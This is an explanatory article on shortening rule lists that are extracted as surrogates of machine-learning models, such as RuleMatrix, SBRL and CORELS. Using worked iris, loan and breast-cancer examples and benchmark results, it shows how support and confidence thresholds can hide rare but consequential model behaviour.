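# Shortening extracted rule lists with support and confidence thresholds, and what the shortened list hides

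## How a rule list is extracted from a model and then shortened

Many machine-learning models, including neural networks, make predictions through arithmetic that nobody can usefully read. One way to explain such a model is to train a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate its outputs, and then to read the surrogate. The surrogate often consists of IF-THEN rules, such as "if a patient's blood sugar is above a certain level, then the model predicts diabetes." Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish global explanations, which cover the whole logic of a model, from local ones, which cover a single decision. A rule-based surrogate is usually meant to be global, so somebody who has read all the rules should know roughly what the model does with any case.

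Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that rule sets can become too large when they have to approximate a complex model. Few readers will get through several hundred rules, so designers commonly shorten the list with two filters. One removes or hides rules that apply to few cases, and the other does the same to rules whose predictions often differ from the model's. Neither filter accounts for how serious the cases are. For example, a rule that covers six patients in a thousand is treated the same whether their condition is harmless or fatal. How much a reader loses depends on where in the process the filter is applied.

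*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes a system that extracts rules from any classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes), filters them and draws the result as a matrix. The system is meant for experts in fields such as health care and finance who may have to work with a model but know little about machine learning.

### From the model to the list

RuleMatrix needs the training inputs and the ability to query the model. It does not need the true labels, because the rules are meant to reproduce the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

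It starts by estimating how the training data are distributed. For discrete features, such as sex or blood type, it counts how often each combination of values occurs and takes that frequency as the probability. Continuous features, such as age, get a smoother treatment: within each discrete combination, the program centres a small bell curve on every observed case and averages the curves. The two parts multiply into a joint distribution,

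f(x) = Pr(discrete values) × f(continuous values, given the discrete values).

RuleMatrix draws as many artificial cases as the user wants from this distribution and has the model label them. Ming and colleagues do this because the surrogate should imitate the model on inputs that the training data do not contain, and because a small training set may have too few cases to fit a good list. They treat the model as an "omniscient oracle" that can label any case.

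The artificial cases still contain each combination of discrete values in about the same proportion as the training data. A combination that made up half a percent of the training data makes up about half a percent of the sample, however large the sample is, and one that never occurred has an estimated probability of zero and never appears. Drawing more cases therefore adds examples of a rare group without raising its share of the sample, and the thresholds discussed below are set as shares rather than counts.

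To learn the rules, the program next cuts continuous features into intervals and runs FP-Growth, a standard algorithm that finds all conditions occurring with at least a given frequency. A learner called SBRL then chooses among these candidates and orders them. It searches for a list with a high score by adding, removing and swapping rules at random. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) defines this score, which is higher when a list fits the labels and, through a prior, when it stays near the length and number of conditions per rule that the user specified. The prior only partly limits length. In tests by Ming and colleagues, larger samples produced closer imitation but also much longer lists, so a filtering step follows.

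The output is a rule list, read from the top, in which the first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction. The last entry, the default rule, has no condition and covers all remaining cases. The public description of the RuleMatrix code, *rule matrix py* on GitHub, includes a short example extracted from a neural network that sorts iris flowers into three species. The table gives its four rules with the probability that the program printed for each rule's main label. The counts are reconstructed. They are the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the printed probabilities, assuming that one imaginary case per class was added before the calculation, as Yang and colleagues usually do.

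| Rule | Printed probability | Flowers captured | Model agrees on | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF petal length is below 2.98 cm, THEN setosa | 0.94 | 77 | 74 | 34% | 96% |
| ELSE IF petal width is above 2.06 cm, THEN virginica | 0.96 | 47 | 47 | 21% | 100% |
| ELSE IF petal length is between 2.98 and 4.73 cm, THEN versicolor | 0.95 | 58 | 57 | 26% | 98% |
| ELSE (default) virginica | 0.80 | 42 | 35 | 19% | 83% |

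The counts add up to 224. That fits the code's default of two artificial cases per training case, if the network trained on 112 of the dataset's 150 flowers, or about three quarters.

### Support, confidence and fidelity

A flower with petals 4 cm long and 2.2 cm wide meets the conditions of both the versicolor rule and the rule above it, so the list classes the flower as virginica without using the versicolor rule. Yang and colleagues say that a rule "captures" a case when it is the first in the list whose condition holds, and exactly one rule captures each case. For a rule in a list, "fires on" means the same as "captures".

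Let n be the number of cases, n(j) the number that rule j captures, and m(j) the number of those to which the model gives the label that rule j predicts. Then

support of rule j = n(j) / n

confidence of rule j = m(j) / n(j).

Fidelity belongs to the list as a whole. If F(x) is the model's output for a case and R(x) the list's,

fidelity = (number of cases for which F(x) = R(x)) / n.

For the iris list, that is 74 + 47 + 57 + 35 = 213 of 224 flowers, or 95%. A fairer test uses cases that were not used to fit the list, and Ming and colleagues measure fidelity on a separate test set.

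Confidence and fidelity both measure how well the rules match the model, not whether the model is right. A rule with 100% confidence can describe a mistake that the model always makes. RuleMatrix therefore shows each rule's agreement with the model separately from the model's errors. Each row of the matrix is a rule, and each column is a feature. The rule's fidelity appears beside its row, coloured green above 80 and red below 50, next to a bar whose stripes mark the cases the model got wrong.

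Support is defined in two ways. The term comes from research on shopping baskets. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) defines a rule's support as the share of all transactions that contain both its condition and its outcome. For the rule "90% of customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk", this is the share that contain bread, butter and milk. Many explanation tools count the condition alone, as does Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Decision Rules*. In the chapter's example, 100 of 1,000 houses are big and in a good location, and 85 of those 100 have a high value. The rule "big and well located, therefore high value" has a support of 10% by the chapter's definition and 8.5% by the 1993 definition, so a minimum of 9% would keep the rule under the first and remove it under the second. In the manual of an R package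 for association rules, Hahsler's entry *coverage* avoids the ambiguity by using that word for the frequency of the condition alone.

A rule's support also depends on its position in the list. If an earlier rule already covers 60 of the 100 houses that match a rule, 40 remain, and the later rule's support within the list is 4%. So low support can mean that a situation is rare, or only that the rule comes late in the list and earlier rules already cover most of its cases.

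### Excluding, deleting and collapsing

A minimum support threshold can be used to exclude candidate rules before a list exists, delete rules from a finished list, or collapse them on screen. All three are called "filtering", but their consequences for the reader differ considerably.

Excluding some conditions is hard to avoid because the number of possible conditions grows exponentially with the number of items. According to the software article *arulesViz*, a database with n distinct items can yield up to 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more items, which is 1,048,555 for 20 items. Raising the minimum support is the usual way to keep the result manageable, but the article notes that this also removes potentially interesting rules. Bayesian rule lists have used such thresholds from early on. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), Letham and colleagues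 mined their candidates with FP-Growth under a minimum support and a maximum number of conditions. Yang and colleagues treat the restriction to frequent conditions as an approximation that narrows the search.

The thresholds used in practice can be coarse. The manual for *sbrl*, an R version of SBRL by Yang, Chen and colleagues, lists a default minimum support of 10%, with separate settings for positive and negative cases. The medical study *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* (2021) mined rules at 10% support and 80% confidence, and kept these values after other thresholds failed to improve the model's performance. Average performance is a weak test of these thresholds because a pattern that applies to one patient in fifty can barely change it.

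A combination of conditions can never be more frequent than any one of its parts, so when a feature value falls below the minimum support, every combination that includes it does too. In an example from Molnar's chapter, the minimum is 10% but only 5% of houses are big, so no rule can mention big houses. Those houses stay in the data, where other rules or the default rule will label them, and the finished list doesn't show that anything is missing.

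A list built from frequent conditions still contains rare rules, because FP-Growth counts every case that meets a condition, whereas a rule in the list captures only the cases that earlier rules did not. A condition that holds for 12% of cases can therefore end up as a rule with a support of 1%. This is why RuleMatrix, which mines its candidates by frequency, still has low-support rules to filter afterwards.

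Deleting a rule changes the surrogate itself. Yang and colleagues explain that when SBRL removes a rule, each case the rule had captured passes to the next rule whose condition it meets, or to the default if it meets none. Deleting the versicolor rule from the iris list would send its 58 flowers to the default, which predicts virginica and matches the model's output for only one of them. Fidelity would drop from 95% to 70%. Choosing a new label for the default can repair part of the damage. The model predicts versicolor for 64 of the 100 flowers that now reach the default, so changing its label to versicolor brings fidelity back up to 83%, although the other 36 get the wrong label. No sensible threshold would remove a rule that covers a quarter of the cases, but the cases of a very small rule move down the list in the same way, and fidelity then hardly changes.

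RuleMatrix collapses the rules that fall below a threshold into a closed entry, which the user can click to expand. This does not change the surrogate, so its predictions and fidelity stay the same. It does lower the set coverage, the share of all cases that at least one displayed rule describes. Readers see the hidden rules only if they think to expand the entry. The published software collapses rules by default, with a minimum support of 0.01, according to the documentation of its display module, npm's *The front end module for rule matrix*. Expanding the entry restores only rules that the learner put in the list, not conditions that FP-Growth discarded as infrequent.

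Ming and colleagues justify the support and confidence filters as ways to reduce the burden on the reader. They also write that rules with little support "are seldom fired and are not salient", and that rules with low confidence do little to tell the classes apart. They estimate that with the filters a user can explore a list of more than 100 rules "with no major cognitive burden".

The reason for the support filter confuses how often a rule fires with how salient it is. Salience depends on what the reader wants to know, and a doctor who asks when a model is likely to fail may well care most about the unusual patients. Agrawal and colleagues had a better argument for their shopping data. They tied support to statistical significance, since a regularity seen in a handful of baskets may be chance, and they added that a shop has business reasons to prefer common patterns. They still allowed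 that a weakly supported rule might merely be one to consider later. The statistical argument is much weaker for a model. A shop cannot repeat last year's sales to see whether a pattern holds up, but someone explaining a model can generate a thousand more cases that meet a doubtful rule's condition and have the model label them all. Ming and colleagues themselves recommend using the model as an oracle in this way to fit the list. If a surrogate's rule has little evidence behind it, that is therefore a reason to sample more in that region before hiding the rule.

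Filtering by confidence is easier to justify than filtering by support, because a rule whose label matches the model's output only half the time describes the model poorly and will mislead a reader who trusts it. But such a rule also shows where the surrogate fails to capture what the model does, and removing the rule hides that failure.

### The breast-cancer scenario

Ming and colleagues illustrate the filter with an invented user, Mary, a medical student who wants to know what a neural network has learned about breast cancer. The scenario shows how the designers expected people to use the tool, but it isn't evidence of what real readers do.

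The dataset is real and holds 699 specimens that doctors took with a fine needle, each with cell characteristics graded from 1 to 10. The network classifies 97.3% of the training specimens and 97.1% of the test specimens correctly. Mary extracts a list of 12 rules and notices that rules 6 to 12 have little support in the training data. She sets the minimum support to 0.014, which collapses those seven rules into one entry. Of the rules that remain, the first predicts malignancy with a probability of 0.99 when the score for marginal adhesion is above 5, which agrees with her knowledge that cancer cells lose their adhesion. Rule 3, which has the largest support, predicts a benign result when the score for bland chromatin, a measure of the texture of the nucleus, is 1 or less. She finds this rule interesting as a quick way to recognise benign cells.

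The threshold limits how many specimens the closed entry can cover. If the threshold of 0.014 is a share of all 699 specimens, it equals 9.8 specimens, so each hidden rule covers at most nine and the seven together cover at most 63, or 9% of the data. If it is a share of a training set containing three quarters of the data, the split that Ming and colleagues use for other datasets, each rule covers at most seven of 524 specimens. One of the seven hidden rules is very likely the default rule. *A python interface of Scalable Bayesian Rule List*, the documentation for the Python code that fits the list, always places the default last, and Ming and colleagues count it as a rule in their diabetes example.

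The closed entry covers up to 9% of the data, more than three times the 2.7% of training specimens that the network misclassifies, so it could contain all of those errors or none. In the scenario, Mary only glances at the seven rules' support figures before choosing a threshold that folds the rules into this entry. She never opens it, so she never learns whether any of the seven predicts cancer. A user who starts from the software's default setting doesn't get even that first glance at rules below 1%.

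## What the arithmetic of support and confidence implies

Support and confidence change differently when a rule becomes more specific. That difference explains much of what the two filters do to a list, and the reader can work out these effects by hand.

### What happens when a rule gains a condition

Support can only fall or stay the same as a rule gains conditions, as with the big houses in Molnar's chapter, because every case that meets the longer rule's conditions also meets the shorter rule's. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* calls this the anti-monotone property. A measure f has it if f(Y) ≤ f(X) whenever the itemset X is a subset of Y. The property also holds for a rule inside a list, as long as the rules above it stay the same. Cases excluded by the added condition pass down the list, so later rules may gain support.

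Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, built the Apriori algorithm on this property. The algorithm first counts single items and discards those below the minimum support. In each later round, it joins the surviving combinations into candidates one item longer, discards every candidate that contains an already discarded combination, and counts the rest.

*Association Analysis* uses an example of five shopping baskets. One holds only milk and bread. Another holds eggs, beer, bread and diapers, and a third holds cola, beer, milk and diapers. The last two hold milk, bread and diapers, plus beer in one and cola in the other.

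A combination must occur in at least three baskets to be kept. Cola and eggs drop out in the first round. The other four items form six pairs, of which bread with beer and milk with beer are too rare. That leaves one possible triple, bread with milk and diapers, which occurs in only two baskets. The program has counted 13 combinations, compared with 41 if it had tried every combination of up to three items.

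Confidence, unlike support, can rise or fall when a condition is added to a rule. Four of the baskets contain milk and two of those also contain beer, so the rule "milk, therefore beer" has a confidence of 50%. If the condition becomes "milk and diapers", confidence rises to two out of three. If it becomes "milk and bread", confidence falls to one out of three. An extra condition can reduce both the number of cases that meet the conditions and the number that also have the outcome, and the change in confidence depends on which number falls by the larger proportion.

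*Association Analysis* proves one exception, for rules made from the same set of items. Moving an item from a rule's condition to its outcome never raises the confidence. "Milk and diapers, therefore beer" has a confidence of two out of three. Moving diapers to the outcome gives "milk, therefore diapers and beer", which has a confidence of two out of four, because four baskets contain milk and only two of them also contain diapers and beer. This is of little use for explaining a classifier, where the outcome is always the model's label alone and no item can be moved into it.

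A program can apply a minimum support before it knows what any rule predicts, and removing a rare condition also removes every refinement of it. The program must then calculate confidence separately for each remaining rule. In the five baskets, eggs occur once, together with beer, so "eggs, therefore beer" has a confidence of 100%. Apriori discards eggs in the first round without calculating that confidence. This loss is harmless, because one basket is too little evidence for a rule. But with a minimum support of 2% and 10,000 cases, Apriori also discards a condition that holds for 199 of them, without calculating the confidence of any rule that contains it.

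Adding a condition to a rule can raise its confidence, so a rule with low confidence may need only one more condition to become a good one.

### A length penalty is also a support threshold

A designer who distrusts thresholds might leave them out and simply ask the learner for a short list. This turns out to bring a threshold back in. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, a program that finds the best possible rule list under a simple score and proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

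score = error + λK,

where error is the share of cases that the list labels wrongly, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ (lambda) is a penalty that the user chooses. With λ = 0.01, an additional rule costs as much as mislabelling 1% of the cases. CORELS normally learns from true labels. For a surrogate the labels are the model's outputs, and the error is then 1 minus the fidelity.

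Now take the best list and delete one rule, which catches a share s of all cases. Every case that some other rule caught still goes to that same rule, so only the share s has to find a new label further down. At worst the list gets all of those cases wrong, and the error rises by s. At the same time the list is one rule shorter, and the penalty falls by λ. So

new score ≤ old score + s − λ.

If s were smaller than λ, the new list would beat the best list, which is impossible. So every rule in the best list must catch at least a share λ of the cases.

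The bound can be tightened. Deleting a rule can only add errors on cases that the rule had labelled correctly, and their share is the rule's support multiplied by its confidence c. The same argument then gives

s × c ≥ λ.

So a penalty on length works as a single threshold on the product of support and confidence, even if the user never set one. To save computation, Angelino and colleagues use the weaker bound and mine only conditions with a support of at least λ. They also derive a cap on length. With two possible labels, a list with only a default is right at least half the time, so its score is at most 0.5. The best list can't score worse than that, so λK is at most 0.5 and K is at most 1/(2λ). That is 50 rules for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.005.

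All this holds for the best list under this particular score. Angelino and colleagues note that even the basic support bounds fail for "falling" rule lists, which must run from high-risk groups down to low-risk ones. The theorem also doesn't apply exactly to SBRL, the learner inside RuleMatrix, because SBRL searches at random and uses a different score. But when a score rewards brevity, removing a rule with low support usually hurts the score least.

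The hidden threshold is easy to overlook in one of Angelino and colleagues' own datasets, which covers 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict who will face a new charge within two years. They offered CORELS conditions about race, found that none of the best lists used one, and therefore left race out of most of their later analysis. The penalty was 0.005, so a rule had to apply to at least 0.5% of the records to appear in a best list. Native American and Asian defendants each made up less than that, and the researchers had merged them into the category "other". Had they kept the two groups separate, no best list could have contained a rule about either, whatever the data showed. The threshold doesn't exclude rules about the larger groups, so their absence is better evidence that a race condition would not have improved the score.

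### Ten thousand loan decisions

An invented example shows how the two filters affect a whole list. A bank's model has approved or rejected 10,000 applications, and a surrogate approximates it with eight rules and a default. R6 applies to applicants from one postcode, and R7 to applicants who left the income field blank.

| Rule | Cases caught | Support | Confidence | Label | Model agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
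| R1 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.98 | reject | 2,940 |
| R2 | 2,500 | 25% | 0.95 | approve | 2,375 |
| R3 | 1,800 | 18% | 0.92 | approve | 1,656 |
| R4 | 900 | 9% | 0.90 | reject | 810 |
| R5 | 700 | 7% | 0.62 | approve | 434 |
| R6 (postcode) | 90 | 0.9% | 1.00 | reject | 90 |
| R7 (blank field) | 40 | 0.4% | 1.00 | approve | 40 |
| R8 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.95 | approve | 19 |
| Default | 950 | 9.5% | 0.84 | reject | 798 |

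The list matches the model's prediction on 9,162 cases, a fidelity of 91.62%. We assume that a case that loses its rule meets no later condition, so it falls to the default.

A minimum support of 2%, or 200 cases, deletes R6, R7 and R8, and their 150 cases now get the label "reject". The model also outputs "reject" for all 90 of R6's cases, none of R7's and one of R8's. Fidelity falls by 0.58 percentage points to 91.04%, a loss few people would object to for a list that is three rules shorter.

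On R7's cases, however, fidelity has gone from 100% to zero. Somebody who reads the shortened list will conclude that the model turns down applicants who leave the income field blank and who meet none of the earlier rules, when in fact it approves every one of them. The overall figure hardly moves because these applicants are 0.4% of the total. In general,

loss of fidelity = s × (c − g),

where g is the share of the deleted rule's cases for which the new label happens to match the model's output. The loss can never exceed s, so removing a rule with low support always looks cheap. That guarantee covers one rule at a time. A list with 80 rules of 0.5% each has 40% of its cases in rules that a 1% threshold would remove.

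Deleting R6 causes a different kind of loss. The default would reject its applicants anyway, so c and g are both 1 and deleting the rule changes no predictions. CORELS would drop R6 under any positive penalty, since doing so lowers its objective by λ and adds no errors. Yet the postcode was probably the most interesting part of the list. The model rejects 84% of the applicants who reach the default. If the postcode and whatever goes with it made no difference, all 90 of the rule's applicants would be rejected less than once in six million tries. Fidelity compares only labels, so it doesn't fall when R6 is deleted, but a reader of the shortened list can't learn from it that these rejections are connected to where people live.

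The confidence filter, with a minimum of 0.8, then deletes R5. The model approved 434 of R5's applicants and rejected 266. The default rejects all 700, so the list now matches the model on 266 of them instead of 434, and fidelity drops to 89.36%.

| List | Fidelity | Average confidence of the rules above the default | Cases in the default | Confidence of the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 91.62% | 92.4% | 950 | 84.0% |
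| Without R6 to R8 | 91.04% | 92.3% | 1,100 | 80.8% |
| Without R5 to R8 | 89.36% | 94.9% | 1,800 | 64.2% |

Filtering has made the list as a whole worse, although the four remaining rules look better than the original eight, with an average confidence of almost 95%. The disagreement has moved into the default rule, which now covers 18% of all applicants with a confidence of 64%. That is well below the filter's 80% threshold, but the default has to stay because the list needs one.

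Any filter that uses confidence will have this effect. If a model has two outputs, a confidence of 0.62 means that 38% of the cases a rule covers get the other output. A minimum confidence of 0.8 therefore removes exactly the rules for which more than 20% of cases get the other output. The shortened list describes the cases that the model treats uniformly and leaves out the applicants for whom the decision could have gone either way.

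A mixed region often means that the surrogate lacks a condition. If one more question, such as whether the applicant owns a home, separated R5's 434 approvals from its 266 rejections, two rules with a confidence of 1.00 could replace it. Both would pass the 2% support threshold, and the fidelity of the full list would rise to 94.28%. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. Their program TREPAN imitates a neural network with a decision tree and always extends the tree next at the node n with the highest value of

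f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. Applied to the loan list, the formula gives R5 a value of 0.0266, the highest of all the entries; the default comes second with 0.0152. TREPAN would start work at the very rule that the confidence filter throws away. Deleting R5 can still be sensible if nobody can find the missing condition, but an entry such as "mixed: 62% approved" would then be more honest than the default's label.

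### How much seven cases prove

The best argument for a minimum support is that a handful of cases proves little. Suppose a rule fired on seven cases and the model gave the rule's label every time. The observed confidence is 100%. But if the model gave that label to only 65% of all such cases, seven matches in a row would still turn up about one time in twenty, since 0.65 multiplied by itself seven times is 0.05. The 95% one-sided lower bound on the rule's confidence is therefore just 0.65. For n matches out of n it is

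lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

Medical researchers use the mirror image of this formula. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n) on the rate of a side effect that none of n patients has suffered, where α is the accepted risk of error. In their example, up to 31% of patients on starting doses of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses any hearing, one can say with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence. In the breast-cancer scenario, each hidden rule also covers at most seven specimens if the threshold refers to the training data.

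The bound of 0.65 is a little too high, because it assumes that somebody picked the rule before looking at the cases. A learner instead searches many conditions for those that fit. If a model approves half of all applicants, a condition that is unrelated to the decision and covers seven people has a 1 in 64 chance of a unanimous result. Among 10,000 such conditions, about 156 would look like perfect rules.

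There is good reason to be suspicious of tiny rules, but it supports a minimum number of cases rather than a minimum share. R7 fired on 40 applications and matched the model's decision on all of them, which puts the lower bound on its confidence at 0.93. That is higher than the observed confidence of R3 and R4, which both filters keep. For R6, which matched on 90 out of 90, the bound is 0.97. Luck in the search doesn't explain these results either, since an irrelevant condition would produce 40 unanimous decisions about once in 550 billion tries. Only R8, with 19 matches out of 20 and a lower bound of 0.78, is doubtful. A percentage threshold also discards rules backed by more evidence as the dataset grows. A threshold of 2% removes rules with up to 13 cases from a set of 699, and rules with up to 199 cases from a set of 10,000.

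### Asking the model again

Even a rule with only seven cases can be tested further, because the model can label a thousand new cases that meet the rule's condition. If its labels match the rule on all 1,000, the lower bound rises from 0.65 to 0.997. If they match on only 700, the rule's true confidence is close to 0.7, and the first seven matches were luck that occurs about 8% of the time. Either result resolves the doubt about the rule's confidence. It also avoids the problem of the learner's search, because the new cases played no part in choosing the rule.

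To decide how to split a node, TREPAN collects all the conditions on the path to that node, generates artificial cases that satisfy them, and has the network label each one. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial together, for every split in their experiments. They point out that ordinary tree learners choose the lowest splits badly because few training cases reach them, and that querying the network removes this limit. TREPAN also keeps querying before it treats a node as containing only one class. It stops when there is less than a 5% chance that the main class's true share is below 95%. By the exact formula, 59 identical labels in a row are enough.

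The number of draws needed depends heavily on how one generates the cases. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws cases from the whole distribution and discards those that don't meet the condition. R7 catches 0.4% of applications, so getting 1,000 usable cases would take about 250,000 draws. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate usable cases without discarding any. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data, cut the curves off at the limits a rule sets for each feature, and draw from the truncated distribution. For a model of diabetes risk trained on 404 patients, they used 1,000 new samples at each node.

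They also checked whether the extra sampling yields a more stable explanation. They used each of two methods to extract ten trees from the diabetes model, then measured the fraction of corresponding nodes that were identical between two trees. With 2,000 samples, the fraction was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for an older one that relies on rejection sampling. With 20,000 samples, it was 0.67 and 0.25. The older method barely improved with ten times as many samples because so few of the draws reach the deep and rare parts of the tree.

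Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the sampling error disappears and the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. A small tree can still be a poor copy of the model, however well it is estimated. The theorem also measures closeness over the whole distribution, so two trees that agree on 99.5% of cases may disagree on every applicant in a region as rare as R7's.

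Re-querying has practical limits too. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution, so it can produce combinations that no real applicant would have, and the model's behaviour on those may be irrelevant. The seven original cases may also lie in a small part of the region that the rule describes, in which case the artificial cases test a broader claim than the original ones did. Anyone with access to the model can gather more evidence on a low-support rule by sampling more cases, but an outside auditor who receives only a record of past decisions cannot. For that auditor, a rule with seven cases stays doubtful, and a minimum count makes sense.

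To find out what R6 means, the bank could also resubmit the 90 rejected applications with a different postcode and everything else unchanged. If the model approves many of them, the postcode itself affects the decision. If it rejects them all again, the postcode probably doesn't affect the decision but is correlated with another feature that does. The test takes 90 queries, but someone has to see R6 first to think of running it.

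### Behaviour that never enters the sample

Targeted queries can confirm or refute a rule that a learner has found, but they don't help with behaviour that left no trace in the data. Suppose a model does something odd in one case out of 1,000. A random sample of 699 cases, the size of the breast-cancer dataset, has a 49.7% chance (0.999^699) of containing no example of it. It takes 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

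Drug safety has the same problem, since a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. The standard remedy is the "rule of three". If none of n patients has had a given reaction, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a reaction nobody observed in the trials may still exist, and adds that the rule also applies to subgroups. The limit is 0.43% for 699 specimens but 10% for a subgroup of 30, so a large dataset can still provide very little evidence about how a model treats a small group within it.

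Drawing more artificial cases at random makes it less likely that the sample will miss a rare behaviour by chance, as long as the generator can produce such cases. A behaviour with a frequency of 0.001 will almost certainly appear in a sample of 10,000, about ten times on average. It still won't appear in the explanation if the learner mines its conditions with a minimum support of 1%, so a larger sample helps the reader only if the threshold is also lowered.

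### Multiplying frequency by cost

A support threshold treats every case as equally important. In insurance or engineering, people usually rank risks by how often something happens multiplied by how much damage it does, and rules can be ranked in the same way:

weight of a rule = support × cost per case,

where the cost is what it would mean, on average, to be wrong about how the model treats one of the rule's cases.

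R5 catches 700 applicants and R7 catches 40, so R7 outweighs R5 if its cost per case is more than 17.5 times as high. Such a ratio is plausible. For example, if R5 concerns small loans to borderline applicants, a mistaken belief about the model might cost the bank $500 on average, while if R7 concerns large loans to people who have stated no income, it might cost $10,000. The totals would then be 700 × $500 = $350,000 for R5 and 40 × $10,000 = $400,000 for R7. The required ratio is lower if one counts only the additional cases that the list gets wrong after a deletion. Deleting R5 adds 168 of those and deleting R7 adds 40, so R7 outweighs R5 if its cost per case is more than 4.2 times as high. TREPAN's formula already multiplies frequency by error and lacks only a factor for cost.

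One could build the cost into the learner. Suppose each wrong label in a certain group of cases counts w times as much as an ordinary one. By the same argument as before, a rule for that group can stay in the best list only if

w × s × c ≥ λ.

With λ = 0.01, R7 fails this test when w is 1, because its support times its confidence is 0.004. It passes when w is 2.5 or more. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their lists leave out the costs of true and false positives. They say that CORELS could weight the two classes differently, but they don't pursue this.

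In one experiment, Angelino and colleagues lowered the effective support threshold for some rules by resampling the training data. They used New York police records from 2008 to 2012, which contain 325,800 cases in which officers frisked or searched somebody on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Officers found a weapon in 3.3% of these cases. A list that always predicts "no weapon" therefore has an error of only 0.033, so without resampling, the best list at λ = 0.01 could have had at most three rules. Resampling to correct the imbalance increased the training set from about 293,000 records to 566,839, which implies that each weapon case now counted roughly 29 times. A rule that catches only weapon cases then needs about 200 of the original records, or 0.07% of them, to reach the 1% bound, so the effective threshold for such rules fell by a factor of about 15.

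Weighting by cost relies on debatable estimates, whereas anyone can count cases. If being wrong about R7 cost $8,000 per case instead of $10,000, R5 would rank ahead again on the simple weighting. But using a support threshold also means assuming something about costs, namely that all cases matter equally, and for loans or tumours that is almost certainly wrong. A rough guess that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm will usually be closer to the truth.

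R6 is harder to justify keeping, because deleting it changes no labels. A score that counts wrong labels gives no reason to keep it, however heavily one weights them. But deleting it hides the fact that applicants from one postcode never get a loan, which could matter a great deal if the postcode stands in for ethnicity. A bank can decide in advance to keep conditions about postcodes, age or nationality visible whatever their support. For conditions nobody anticipated, a person has to read the rule before anyone can judge how much it would matter to miss it.

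## Benchmark tests of thresholds, list length and fidelity

The amount of a real model that a threshold removes depends on how many of the model's rules are rare and how much they overlap, so it can't be worked out by arithmetic alone. Several research groups have varied a threshold or a length limit and measured the result on public datasets. They mostly score the whole list by an average such as fidelity, which changes little when a rare rule is lost, and none examines the rules that the threshold removed.

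### Closer imitation needs longer lists

In an early test, Ming and colleagues varied RuleMatrix's sampling rate, which is the number of artificial cases it draws for each training case. They trained neural networks with four hidden layers on three datasets (shellfish measurements, bank marketing and diabetes) and tried six rates from 0.25 to 8, with ten runs of each. Fidelity on held-out cases generally rose with the rate, but the lists became much longer. They advise starting at a rate of 1 and raising it until fidelity is good or the list becomes too long (60 rules, for example).

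This cap keeps the list short by limiting queries to the model, which hurts rare groups most. A combination of values found in 5 of 1,000 training cases gets about 5 artificial cases at a rate of 1 and about 40 at a rate of 8. Forty identical outputs would be good evidence for a rule, but five could easily be luck.

Ming and colleagues then measured fidelity on seven datasets, for neural networks of different depths and for a support vector machine, a classifier that here separates the classes with a curved boundary. They used a sampling rate of 2 for the Adult census data and 4 for the rest. The table gives the average fidelity over ten runs, in percent.

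| Dataset | Network, 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Diabetes | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 |
| Adult | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |

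Most of these figures look reassuring, but they could hide large failures in parts of the data. The abalone data have four age classes, and the oldest contains 364 of the 4,177 animals, or 8.7%. If a network predicts that class about as often as it occurs, a list could mislabel every animal the network puts in that class and still reach a fidelity of 91%, higher than any abalone figure in the table.

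The figures also don't measure the effects of RuleMatrix's support and confidence filters, which don't change fidelity. Ming and colleagues don't report how much set coverage remains after filtering.

### A sweep over support and confidence

Yuan and colleagues ran a much fuller test with a method they call Hierarchical Surrogate Rules, which produces an unordered set of rules instead of a list. Several rules can apply to the same case, and there is no default rule, so some cases may match no rule.

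The program sorts the values of each feature into bins, by default "low", "medium" and "high". It then trains a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, to imitate the model. Each node in a tree gives a rule made up of the conditions on the path to it. The program searches every tree from the top and, on each path, stops at the first node that has enough cases, enough confidence (which Yuan and colleagues call rule fidelity) and not too many conditions. It ignores everything below that node.

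Stopping early keeps rules short and broad, but it can hide exceptions. Suppose the minimum confidence is 85% and a rule covers 1,000 loan applicants, of whom the model rejects 860. The program accepts the rule and doesn't search further down that tree for what the other 140 have in common.

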